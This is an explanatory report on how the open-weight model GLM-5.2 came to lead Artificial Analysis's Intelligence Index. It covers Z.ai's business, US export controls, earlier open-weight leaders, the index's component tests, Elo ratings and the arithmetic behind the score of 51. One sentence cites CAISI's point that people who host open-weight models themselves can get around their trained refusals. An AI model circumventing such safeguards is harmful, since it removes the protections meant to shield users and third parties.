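# GLM-5.2's lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

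## The model, the company and the index

GLM-5.2 is a large language model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 16 June 2026, Z.ai released the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. The same day, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave it 51 points out of 100 on version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten component scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced it as the leader among open-weight models, seven points ahead of the next two. It is usually counted as fourth overall, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI that people can use only through those companies' products or paid interfaces. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, ranked it third among the models then available, probably because Anthropic had just suspended access to Claude Fable 5.

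### Z.ai

Z.ai began in 2019 as a spin-out from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Until July 2025 it called itself Zhipu AI abroad, and many sources still use that name. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology, and HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* (2026) record a later change of name to Z.AI Co., Ltd., with a new stock short name from 17 July 2026.

GLM stands for General Language Model. Z.ai roughly doubled the size of its flagship with GLM-5 in February 2026, from the 355 billion parameters of GLM-4.5 to 744 billion, according to the company's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. GLM-5.1 followed in the spring. GLM-5.2 reached paying subscribers of Z.ai's coding service on 13 June, three days before Z.ai put the weights online (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*).

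Z.ai gives its best model away but earns money from installing and running models for customers. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* put revenue at RMB 724 million, more than double the year before. Almost three quarters of it came from installing models on customers' own machines or private clouds, and the rest from access to models that Z.ai runs itself. The company lost RMB 4.7 billion that year and spent more than four times its revenue on research and development. Growth then sped up. Mo and Baptista's Reuters report, *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*, put revenue for the first six months of 2026 at RMB 954 million, more than in the whole of 2025, and the net loss at RMB 2 billion. Open weights expose Z.ai to competition and may take some of this business, because other firms can run the same model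 and charge for it, as at least eight did at launch.

The company has a poor standing with the US government, though agencies have treated it differently. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine related companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them goods and technology covered by US export rules. Officials refuse these licences by default. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" through AI research. The listing restricts what others may supply to Z.ai, especially advanced American chips. It does not stop Z.ai from publishing a model or Americans from downloading one, and US hosting firms such as Fireworks and Baseten offered GLM-5.2 from the start.

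Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and that the company already had all the core technology it needed, according to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* (2025). The models that followed support part of that reply. But in its results announcement, the company also described a shortage of computing power since February 2026, which it attributed to demand. It is hard to tell from outside how much the export controls contributed. In November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to extend its restrictions to Chinese firms' renting of US chips in third countries, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

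The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies". The edition published six days before the release of GLM-5.2's weights includes Alibaba and Tencent, both investors in Z.ai, but not Z.ai itself (Department of Defense, *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026)). The list covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, so Z.ai's absence does not mean the Pentagon has cleared it. CAISI, the AI testing centre within the US standards agency NIST, tested GLM-5.2 and judged that it was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release (CAISI (2026)). CAISI used its own evaluations and has no evident reason to favour a company on the Entity List, so its finding gives the ranking some support.

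### What "open-weight" means

A language model is, in effect, a very long calculation that predicts what comes next in a text. Training sets the numbers used in that calculation, which are called parameters or weights. Anyone with the weights file and software to run it has a working copy of the model. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the file, sells only access to the model, and can change it, raise its price or withdraw it.

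GLM-5.2 takes up 1.51 terabytes, as Willison reported, or two bytes for each of its roughly 750 billion parameters. Z.ai also publishes a version that stores each parameter in one byte, which halves the size. Both versions are far too large for an ordinary computer. Anyone may legally download them, but running either one takes a server with several data-centre chips, so most people who want to use the model will pay a hosting company.

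Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the material, including for profit, provided that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. This report calls the model "open-weight" because Z.ai did not publish the training data. Outsiders can run and modify the model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. Z.ai calls it "open-source", a looser use of the term that is common in the industry.

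Z.ai cannot recall copies of the weights it has published or enforce the refusals it trained into the model. CAISI pointed out that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist hostile prompts.

### Tokens, reasoning effort and harnesses

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. A common rule of thumb for English is that a token is three quarters of a word. Companies charge by the token. At launch, Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis found that the model produced about 43,000 output tokens for each task in the index, so the output alone would cost about 19 cents per task at that price.

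GLM-5.2 can take into account up to 1 million tokens of text at once, or perhaps 750,000 English words. This limit, called the context window, is five times as large as GLM-5.1's. The model accepts only text, not images.

Current models usually write out intermediate steps before they reply. This reasoning made up about 37,000 of those 43,000 tokens and does not appear in the answers. The reasoning effort setting controls how much of it a model does. GLM-5.2 has two levels, high and max, and users can also turn reasoning off. Max is the default, and Z.ai tells users to keep it to reproduce benchmark results. Other developers use different names for their levels, such as OpenAI's "xhigh". A benchmark score applies only to the setting at which the model was tested, and GLM-5.2 scored 51 at max.

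Some of the tests in the index are question and answer, and others are agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools before it delivers a result. The software around the model, called a harness, sends it the assignment and a description of the tools. The model then writes a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text, which the model reads before writing its next command. This repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on the number of turns. A long task can fill the context window quickly because the commands and their results accumulate in it.

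The choice of harness can affect the score. A model that can search the web has an advantage over one that cannot, and a model that runs out of turns may fail a task it was about to finish. In version 4.0 of the index, the one before GLM-5.2's release, Artificial Analysis gave models only a command-line terminal and the web. It later raised the limit in GDPval-AA, its test of professional work, from 100 turns to 250. Z.ai reported 81.0 for GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at the command line, while Artificial Analysis measured 78%. Different harnesses or chance variation between runs could cause such a gap.

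### Artificial Analysis

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron founded Artificial Analysis, which is based in San Francisco and opened to the public in 2024, according to AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation*. It tests models, the cloud services that host them and the chips they run on, and publishes comparisons of quality, speed and price. The company says on its website that it has benchmarked more than 500 models and more than 100 hosting providers. Willison described its index as one of the most widely respected independent benchmarks.

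Artificial Analysis does not charge for its public data. According to a machine-written summary of its business on Summify, its income comes from enterprises that subscribe to its reports when deciding which AI to adopt, and from AI companies that commission private benchmarking. The private benchmarking creates a conflict of interest, because Artificial Analysis also ranks AI developers. Credit-rating agencies have long had a similar arrangement, and it has sometimes caused problems.

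Artificial Analysis's investors also have interests in the field. The backers it names include Nat Friedman (Meta), Daniel Gross (the start-up SSI), Andrew Ng (DeepLearning.AI), Adam D'Angelo (OpenAI) and Clem Delangue (the model-sharing site Hugging Face). These affiliations come from a recruiting page, Standout's *artificial analysis*. Ng's investment matters to readers of AI news because DeepLearning.AI reports on the index. Its article on version 4.0, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, disclosed the investment. None of this is evidence that the score was distorted. Several of these investors have ties to American competitors of Z.ai, so it is not clear that any bias would have helped GLM-5.2. Hugging Face, however, hosts the model's weights and gains from popular open models.

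### Why a composite index exists

Any single test of a language model becomes less useful over time. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes how this happened to three tests that the company dropped for version 4.0. On one of them, the competition mathematics test AIME 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 96.9% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 96.7%. When the best models all score near the top, a test can no longer separate them. The scores may also overstate the models' ability. Test questions can end up in the training data, so that a model has in effect seen the answers, and developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to widely quoted tests.

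Averaging over several tests limits how much any one of them can distort the result, and it gives buyers and journalists a single number to compare. It also lets Artificial Analysis replace outdated tests while keeping the index's name. However, scores from different versions are not comparable. GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 51 points and GLM-5.2 later scored 51 on version 4.1, but the two versions use different tests, so the matching scores do not show that the models performed equally well.

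An average also hides how much a model's results vary from test to test. GLM-5.2 answered 89% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 21% on CritPt, a set of unpublished research problems in physics. So its index score of 51 does not mean that it gets about half of everything right. A model's place on the index depends on which tests are included and how much each one counts, and reasonable people could make those choices differently.

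### Elo ratings

In GDPval-AA, models produce documents, spreadsheets and similar work. There is no answer key, because two very different reports can both be good. Artificial Analysis therefore gives two models the same assignment and has other AI models judge which result is better, or whether they tie. It uses many such comparisons to compute each model's rating with the Elo method, which comes from chess.

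Only the difference between two ratings carries information. In the standard formula, if one model's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected share of wins, with a tie counted as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

On the version of GDPval-AA in use in June 2026, GLM-5.2 had a rating of 1524 and MiniMax-M3, an open-weight rival, had 1418. The 106-point difference implies odds of 10^(106/400), or about 1.84 to 1, in favour of GLM-5.2, which means it should win about 65% of comparisons between the two. Against GPT-5.5, rated 1514, the same calculation gives GLM-5.2 only 51%, and Artificial Analysis rightly called those two models effectively level.

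Adding 500 points to every rating would leave all these percentages unchanged, so Artificial Analysis had to fix one point on the scale, and it set human performance at 1000. CAISI uses a similar-looking scale for its own results, but there 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, not of beating another model, so the two sets of numbers cannot be compared.

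## January to early June 2026: who led the open-weight models before GLM-5.2

Between January and mid-June 2026, five new models in turn took the open-weight lead on the Intelligence Index. They came from three Chinese companies, including Z.ai. Artificial Analysis scored them on version 4.0 of the index, which it introduced in January and replaced on the day it announced GLM-5.2's result.

### Version 4.0

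The new version dropped AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice general knowledge) and LiveCodeBench (competition programming), tests on which the best models had little room to improve. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

GDPval-AA, the test of professional work, was one of the three replacements. Its assignments come from an OpenAI dataset that covers 44 occupations in nine industries. CritPt, another replacement, has 71 research problems written by more than 50 physicists. The problems are roughly at the level of a warm-up exercise for a new graduate student. GPT-5.2 did best on CritPt in January, with 11.5%, according to VentureBeat.

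AA-Omniscience, the third, consists of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and the index counts two results from it. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. A model can therefore raise its index score without knowing more, by declining to answer more often, and this affected the order of the open-weight models.

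Artificial Analysis sorted the ten tests into four categories (agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general) and gave each category a quarter of the total weight. The two AA-Omniscience results counted for 6.25% each. The top score fell from 73 to about 50 because Artificial Analysis had removed easy tests and added hard ones, not because the models had changed.

GPT-5.2 led at launch with 50 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (49) and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (48), according to The Decoder. Later accounts put GPT-5.2 at 51. Small revisions may explain the extra point. While version 4.0 was in use, Artificial Analysis updated the GDPval-AA ratings and replaced two of the AI models it used as graders, according to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company also estimated the index's margin of error at less than ±1%. A one-point lead is weak evidence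 that one model is better.

### The succession of leaders

The table shows each open-weight leader on version 4.0, with the best proprietary score at the time.

| From | Open-weight leader | Score | Best proprietary model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January launch | GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 42 | GPT-5.2 | 51 | 9 |
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 47 | GPT-5.2 | 51 | 4 |
| 11 February | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 50 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | 3 |
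| 7 April | GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 51 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 | 57 | 6 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 54 | Three models tied | 57 | 3 |
| Late April | Kimi K2.6, tied with MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | 54 | GPT-5.5 | 60 | 6 |
| 12 June | MiniMax-M3 (MiniMax) | 55 | Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 10 |

Z.ai's GLM-4.7 already led the open-weight models when version 4.0 of the index appeared, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 overtook it within weeks. Kimi K2.5's rating of 1309 on GDPval-AA implied that it would win 66% of comparisons with GLM-4.7, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Kimi K2.5 was also the first open-weight leader to accept images as input.

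GLM-5 took the lead back after 15 days. It was the first open-weight model to reach 50 on version 4.0, and it passed Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 48. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5 Scales Up* put it one point behind GPT-5.2 and three behind Claude Opus 4.6.

Much of GLM-5's eight-point gain over GLM-4.7 came from declining to answer. Its hallucination rate was 56 percentage points lower, which Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026) attributes to the model abstaining more often. Hallucination rate has a weight of 6.25% in the index, so this drop alone added 3.5 points. Users get fewer false answers as a result, but the drop is little evidence that the model can do harder work. GLM-5 also improved on harder work, and its GDPval-AA rating of 1412 was behind only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

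Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April. It scored 51, one point above the company's previous record, which kept Z.ai ahead of the other open-weight developers. The proprietary models Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 both stood at 57, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks*, so the gap between open-weight and proprietary models had doubled since February to six points.

GLM-5.1 led for 13 days, until Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on 20 April. Only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher, all at 57 (Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026)). Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model on only three of the ten tests: GPQA Diamond, SciCode (programming for scientific research) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields). DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out four days later, did slightly better than Kimi K2.6 on five of the others (DeepLearning.AI's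 *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*).

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52 and never led on version 4.0 of the index, probably because it rarely declined to answer questions it could not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gave its hallucination rate as 94%, against 39% for Kimi K2.6. That difference lowered DeepSeek's score by about 3.4 points, and it trailed the leader by two, so V4 Pro would have come first if it had declined to answer as often as Kimi K2.6 without losing any correct answers.

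Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro tied with Kimi K2.6 at 54. Artificial Analysis had tested it by 24 April but did not yet count it as open-weight, because Xiaomi had not published the weights. By 30 April Artificial Analysis counted it as open-weight, and its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed the two models as joint leaders. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had meanwhile reached 60.

The same article compared this six-point gap with the 13-point gap a year earlier, when the best open-weight model scored 22 and the best proprietary model scored 35. But the gap in 2026 depended heavily on who had released a model most recently, and it was wider on the hardest tests. The three best open-weight models scored between 4% and 12% on CritPt, while GPT-5.5 scored 27%. On the command-line test Terminal-Bench Hard, they scored between 43% and 46%, while GPT-5.5 scored 61%.

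Chinese developers had made all ten of the highest-scoring open-weight models at the end of April, but they did not release the weights of every model they made. In early June, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the rankings with decimals, listed Alibaba's closed model Qwen3.7 Max at 56.6, higher than any open-weight model scored on version 4.0.

The last model to take the lead before GLM-5.2 was MiniMax-M3. On 8 June, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points but said it would be the leading open-weight model only "once the weights are released" (Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026)). MiniMax released them on 12 June, according to Modular's *Day Zero* (2026), an announcement from one of the firms that hosted the model, so M3's lead dates from then. M3 led MiMo-V2.5-Pro by 0.9 points before rounding, about the margin of error, and version 4.0 of the index stayed in use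 for only four days after the release.

By then the proprietary models were well ahead again. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 a few days earlier, and it scored 64.9, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. It was about 11 points ahead of Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and the release of MiniMax-M3's weights narrowed the gap to ten points.

### The same models on version 4.1

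On 16 June, Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.1 of the index, which gives more weight to agentic tasks and replaces several tests with harder ones. In the new scores included in the announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3 led the existing open-weight models at 44, followed by Kimi K2.6 at 43 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 42. GLM-5.2 entered the index the same day with a score of 51. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) put it 11 points ahead of GLM-5.1, which implies a score of 40 for GLM-5.1.

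| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 60 | −5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 55 | 44 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | −8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 40 | −11 |

Every model in the table lost points in the new version, but by different amounts, so adding or subtracting a fixed number won't convert scores between versions. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI lost five points, and most of the open-weight models lost 11 or 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a proprietary model, also lost 11, so the larger drops were not limited to open-weight models.

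The change of tests explains much of the fall. Version 4.0 included 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, a simulation of technical support for phone customers, on which GLM-5 had scored 98%. Artificial Analysis replaced it with a harder test about banking, on which GLM-5.1 scored 12%. The banking test makes up 14% of version 4.1, so GLM-5.1's result adds less than two points to its index score, whereas 98% would have added almost 14. Artificial Analysis also removed IFBench, a test of following instructions on which MiniMax-M3 had scored 83%, because it no longer distinguished between the best models.

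DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from fourth among these open-weight models to joint first, partly because version 4.1 of the index cut the weight of the hallucination result from 6.25% to 4%. MiniMax-M3 lost almost two points from the cut, because it had attempted only 30.9% of the AA-Omniscience questions and so rarely gave a false answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro had earned almost nothing from the hallucination result, so the cut barely affected its score. Neither model had changed, and which one counts as better depends partly on how much one values a model declining to answer rather than answering wrongly.

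Z.ai's improvement from GLM-5 to GLM-5.2, four months later, was probably closer to 11 or 12 points than to the one point suggested by their scores of 50 and 51. Those scores are often compared directly, but GLM-5's is from version 4.0 of the index and GLM-5.2's is from version 4.1. GLM-5.1 scored 51 on version 4.0 and 40 on version 4.1. GLM-5 scored one point lower than GLM-5.1 on version 4.0, so it would probably have scored near 40 on version 4.1 as well.

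The models in the table scored five to 12 points lower on version 4.1 than on version 4.0. If the difference were similar for GLM-5.2, it would have scored roughly 56 to 63 on version 4.0. Even the bottom of that range is above MiniMax-M3's 55, the highest score any open-weight model reached on that version.

GDPval-AA ratings from before and after 16 June also aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis re-based the scale on human performance. GLM-5.1's rating of 1535 in April and GLM-5.2's rating of 1524 in June therefore don't show a decline. The change lowered MiniMax-M3 from about 1670 to 1418, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 1890 to 1638. Both dropped by about 250 points, so the gap between them barely changed.

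## 16 June 2026: what version 4.1 of the index measures

GLM-5.2's 51 points combine ten scores from nine tests, because AA-Omniscience supplies two. Artificial Analysis puts each score on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results.

The three agentic tests, GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking, make up half of the index, according to the weights Artificial Analysis published with version 4.1. The table lists all ten components as they stood in June, with the changes Artificial Analysis made later.

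| Component | Weight | Tasks | Attempts at each | Grading in June | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 220 | 1 | AI judges compare two models' work | New judges and rating method (September) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 89 | 3 | Test programs | None |
| τ³-Banking | 14% | 97 | 5 | Mainly the final state of a database | Newer tasks, corrected grader (August) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 2,158 | Not stated | GPT-4o, using an answer key | GPT-5.6 Luna grades (August) |
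| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 8% | 6,000 | Not stated | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, using an answer key | GPT-5.6 Luna grades (August) |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 4% | Same 6,000 | Not stated | Same | Same |
| SciCode | 8% | 288 | Not stated | Test programs | Longer time limit (September) |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | 198 | Not stated | A script reads the chosen letter | None |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 100 | Not stated | Qwen3 235B, using an answer key | GPT-5.6 Luna grades (August), 16 answers corrected (September) |
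| CritPt | 6% | 70 | 5 | The CritPt authors' grading server | Corrected edition (October) |

The τ³-Banking figures are for the edition in use since August, and the June edition may have differed slightly. When a model attempts a task several times, its score is the average over all attempts.

Programs with fixed rules grade about half of the index by weight, and AI models grade the rest. In Humanity's Last Exam, AA-Omniscience and AA-LCR, which together count for 30%, the AI grader only checks whether an answer matches a known correct one. GDPval-AA v2 is the only test that AI models judge without an answer key.

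### GDPval-AA v2, step by step

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias, Proehl and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's dataset of 1,320 tasks written by experienced professionals. An average task takes an expert about seven hours. Artificial Analysis uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, five for each of the dataset's 44 occupations.

In one of these tasks, shown in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the model acts as a sound technician for a touring band. It has to produce a one-page PDF that shows where five musicians, their amplifiers, microphones and monitors go on stage, with numbered lists of the inputs and outputs. The instructions are several paragraphs long and specify, for example, that the drummer's monitor should stand diagonally in front of the drummer "at about the 10 o'clock position".

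In the September revision, GDPval-AA v2.1, Artificial Analysis changed only how it calculates the ratings. Its current description of the earlier steps should therefore also apply to the June test, except for the identity of the judges.

For each task, Artificial Analysis' own harness, Stirrup, starts a fresh, isolated Linux computer with the task's reference files and a large collection of office and programming software. The model can run commands, search the web, read web pages, submit its files or give up. Models that accept images also get a tool for viewing them. GLM-5.2 accepts only text, so it had to lay out slides and diagrams without seeing the result.

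A model has up to 250 turns, each consisting of one message and any tool calls in it. The harness warns the model as it approaches the limit. If the accumulated text fills more than 70% of the context window, the harness prompts the model to summarise its progress and then deletes the earlier turns. This should happen less often with GLM-5.2 than with GLM-5.1 because GLM-5.2 has a window of 1 million tokens. To finish, the model lists the files it is submitting. If it never does, it fails the task regardless of the quality of the files.

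Artificial Analysis then takes two models' submissions for the same task, labels them A and B at random and gives them to a judge along with the assignment and the reference files. The judge receives documents both as text and as images of the pages, so their appearance can influence its choice. Artificial Analysis draws one judge for each comparison from a panel of three from leading AI developers, and that judge alone decides the result.

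Artificial Analysis first spreads a new model's comparisons evenly over tasks, judges and opponents. It then mostly pairs models with similar ratings, because lopsided matches are predictable and add little information.

The last step turns the comparisons into ratings. Let *p_ij* be the share of wins that the Elo formula predicts for model *i* against model *j*, and let *w_ij* be the number of times *i* beat *j*, counting ties as half-wins. Artificial Analysis chooses the ratings that make the observed results most probable by maximising the sum of *w_ij* × ln(*p_ij*) over all ordered pairs of models. This is a Bradley–Terry model. It fits all the results at once and ignores their order, whereas chess ratings change a little after every game. The human experts' rating stays fixed at 1000.

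### Why the published ratings drift

Because the fit uses all comparisons together, adding a new model can change the ratings of existing models even though their files have not changed. Suppose a model rated 1531 is compared with a new one whose other results place it at 1524. The formula predicts that the older model will win 51 of 100 comparisons. If the judges prefer its work in only 45, the next fit has to lower its rating, raise the new model's, or both.

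Artificial Analysis, for example, rated GPT-5.5 at 1531 in its announcement of version 4.1 but at 1514 in its article on GLM-5.2 of the same date. On the previous scale, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 1785 for GPT-5.5 in April, and the rating on its leaderboard had fallen to 1769 by 3 June. Claude Fable 5 fell further, from 1818 in June to about 1756 in a July snapshot reported in the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*.

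Some of this is statistical noise. On the November leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave the 15 highest-rated models 95% confidence intervals of ±18 to ±27 points. GPT-5.5's fall of 17 points would be within those margins, but Fable 5's fall of about 62 would not.

Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when the model joins the index, though the published leaderboard keeps changing. If the index followed those changes, every model's score would shift a little whenever a competitor appeared. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* described the freezing for version 4.0, and systems-analysis.ru described it for GDPval-AA v2.

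A drawback of freezing is that the ratings inside the index come from different dates, so they do not all reflect the same set of opponents. When Artificial Analysis announced GLM-5.2's result, the model was ten points ahead of GPT-5.5 on the leaderboard, at 1524 against 1514. If the index froze GPT-5.5 at 1531, GLM-5.2 was seven points behind it in the index. Both differences are well inside the margin of error.

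### The other two agentic tests

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks in areas including software engineering, system administration and data processing. Examples from Terminal-Bench Hard, its predecessor in the index, give an idea of the range: modernising a COBOL program, recovering a lost password and installing Windows XP. Each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task comes with its own test programs, and counts as solved only if the model passes all of them.

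The new version of the index also lets models take up to 250 steps instead of 100 and removes the old cap of 1 million input tokens per attempt. Most tasks have a two-hour time limit. Artificial Analysis found that these limits don't consistently affect scores and mainly stop models that are stuck in a loop.

In τ³-Banking, developed by the company Sierra, the model works in customer support for a bank. Another AI model, GPT-5.4 Mini in the current setup, plays the customer. The bank has about 700 policy documents, totaling about 195,000 tokens, and the model has to find the relevant ones by keyword search. It must then carry out several actions in the right order. Some of the tools it needs are mentioned only in the documents, not in its tool list.

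The grader mainly checks what changed in the bank's database, for example whether the model opened a dispute or issued a provisional credit. The model scores nothing for a friendly, plausible reply if the account is wrong at the end. An attempt can have up to 200 steps, but here the customer's messages also count.

GLM-5.2 scored only 27% on τ³-Banking, which may partly reflect errors in the grading. In its August update of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a new edition of the test that fixed errors in grading attempts where the model recovered after something went wrong. Some of these attempts were probably marked incorrectly in June. The update also replaced three AI graders, and all the changes together moved most models by less than one index point. The largest increase was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2.

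### The question-and-answer tests

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, and Artificial Analysis uses the 2,158 that need no image, so GLM-5.2 was at no disadvantage here. In June, GPT-4o graded the answers by comparing each one with the official answer. This is much easier than answering the questions, most of which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could not have answered.

On AA-Omniscience, GLM-5.2 attempted 47% of the questions and answered 25.1% of all the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 28.1%, so its non-hallucination score was 71.9%. Non-hallucination has half the weight of accuracy, but it added more points to GLM-5.2's index score, 2.9 compared with 2.0.

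For SciCode, Artificial Analysis splits the research problems into 288 smaller steps, gives the model background notes written by scientists, and runs the resulting Python code against tests. In June the code had 60 seconds to finish. Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds in September because it had been failing code that was correct but slow. GLM-5.2's score of 50% and other models' scores may therefore be slightly too low.

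GPQA Diamond is the only multiple-choice test left in version 4.1. Its 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry have four options each, so random guessing would score about 25%, or 1.5 index points. Experts with doctorates reach 65%, and skilled non-experts with web access reach 34%, according to Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 89%, which leaves little room for later models to score much higher.

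AA-LCR tests reasoning over long documents, such as company reports, government consultations and legal texts. Each of the 100 questions comes with about 100,000 tokens of material, and the answer depends on combining several parts of it. Artificial Analysis wrote the test and later corrected 16 answers in its key. Each question is worth 0.06 index points, so these errors could have changed a model's score by at most about one point, and probably by much less.

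The physics test CritPt counts for as much as GPQA Diamond but is far harder. One of its 71 problems is a public example, so 70 count towards the score. The model first works out a solution, then rewrites the answer as a number, a formula or code that a program can check. Only the CritPt developers' server can grade the answers, and outsiders need approval to use it. The developers later found errors and incomplete statements in some of the problems and corrected them in a second edition. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, which is a lower bound on its score with flawless questions only if none of the errors helped it.

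### How the scores add up to 51

Nine of GLM-5.2's ten component scores are percentages and can go straight into the weighted average. The GDPval-AA v2 rating of 1524 needs a conversion first. The formula is

(rating − 500) / 2000,

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 1 counted as 1. A rating of 500 or less earns nothing, and 2500 earns the full 20 points. Within that range, every 100 rating points are worth exactly one point on the index. A model at the level of the human experts, at 1000, would get five of the 20 points.

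| Component | GLM-5.2's score | Weight | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78% | 16 | 12.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1524, or 51.2% after conversion | 20 | 10.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89% | 6 | 5.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 40% | 12 | 4.8 |
| AA-LCR | 71% | 6 | 4.3 |
| SciCode | 50% | 8 | 4.0 |
| τ³-Banking | 27% | 14 | 3.8 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 71.9% | 4 | 2.9 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 25.1% | 8 | 2.0 |
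| CritPt | 21% | 6 | 1.3 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **51.0** |

The nine percentages contribute 40.8 points and GDPval-AA v2 adds 10.2, for a total of 51.0. Most of the published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, which could change the total by at most about 0.35 points, so it would still round to 51.

The conversion formula is the least certain part of this calculation. The November edition of the methodology gives it only for AA-Briefcase, a test added to the index in September. The evidence that it also applies to GDPval-AA v2 is second-hand and comes from systems-analysis.ru, which attributes the same formula to the methodology as it stood in July. The total of 51 supports the formula but doesn't prove it, since any conversion that gave GLM-5.2 between 9.7 and 10.7 points would have produced the same rounded score.

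GLM-5.1 provides a second, rougher check of the formula. Subtracting the gains that Artificial Analysis reported for GLM-5.2 from that model's scores gives GLM-5.1's percentage scores, which contribute about 32.3 points to the index. GLM-5.1 was rated 1535 on the old GDPval-AA scale. The new scale lowered other models' ratings by about 250, which would put GLM-5.1 near 1285. The formula converts that rating to 7.9 points, for a total of 40.2, close to GLM-5.1's index score of 40. The formula is therefore very probably right for GDPval-AA v2 as well.

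GLM-5.2 earned almost a quarter of its points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It lost the most points on τ³-Banking (10.2 of 14), followed by GDPval-AA v2 (9.8 of 20).

### Cost, time and tokens per task

Version 4.1 also introduced measures of cost, time and output tokens per task. Artificial Analysis calculates each by dividing a model's total for the full index run by the number of tasks. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.46 per task.

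Output accounts for about 19 cents of this and input for the other 27. Agentic tasks use a lot of input because the model processes the whole transcript again at every turn. Providers charge less for recently processed text that they have kept in a cache. Z.ai charged $0.26 per million tokens for cached input and $1.40 for new input. At those prices, 27 cents buys about 190,000 tokens of new input or slightly over 1 million tokens of cached input, so the average amount of input must be between the two. Artificial Analysis began including the cache discount in its cost figures with version 4.1, which makes them more realistic for agents.

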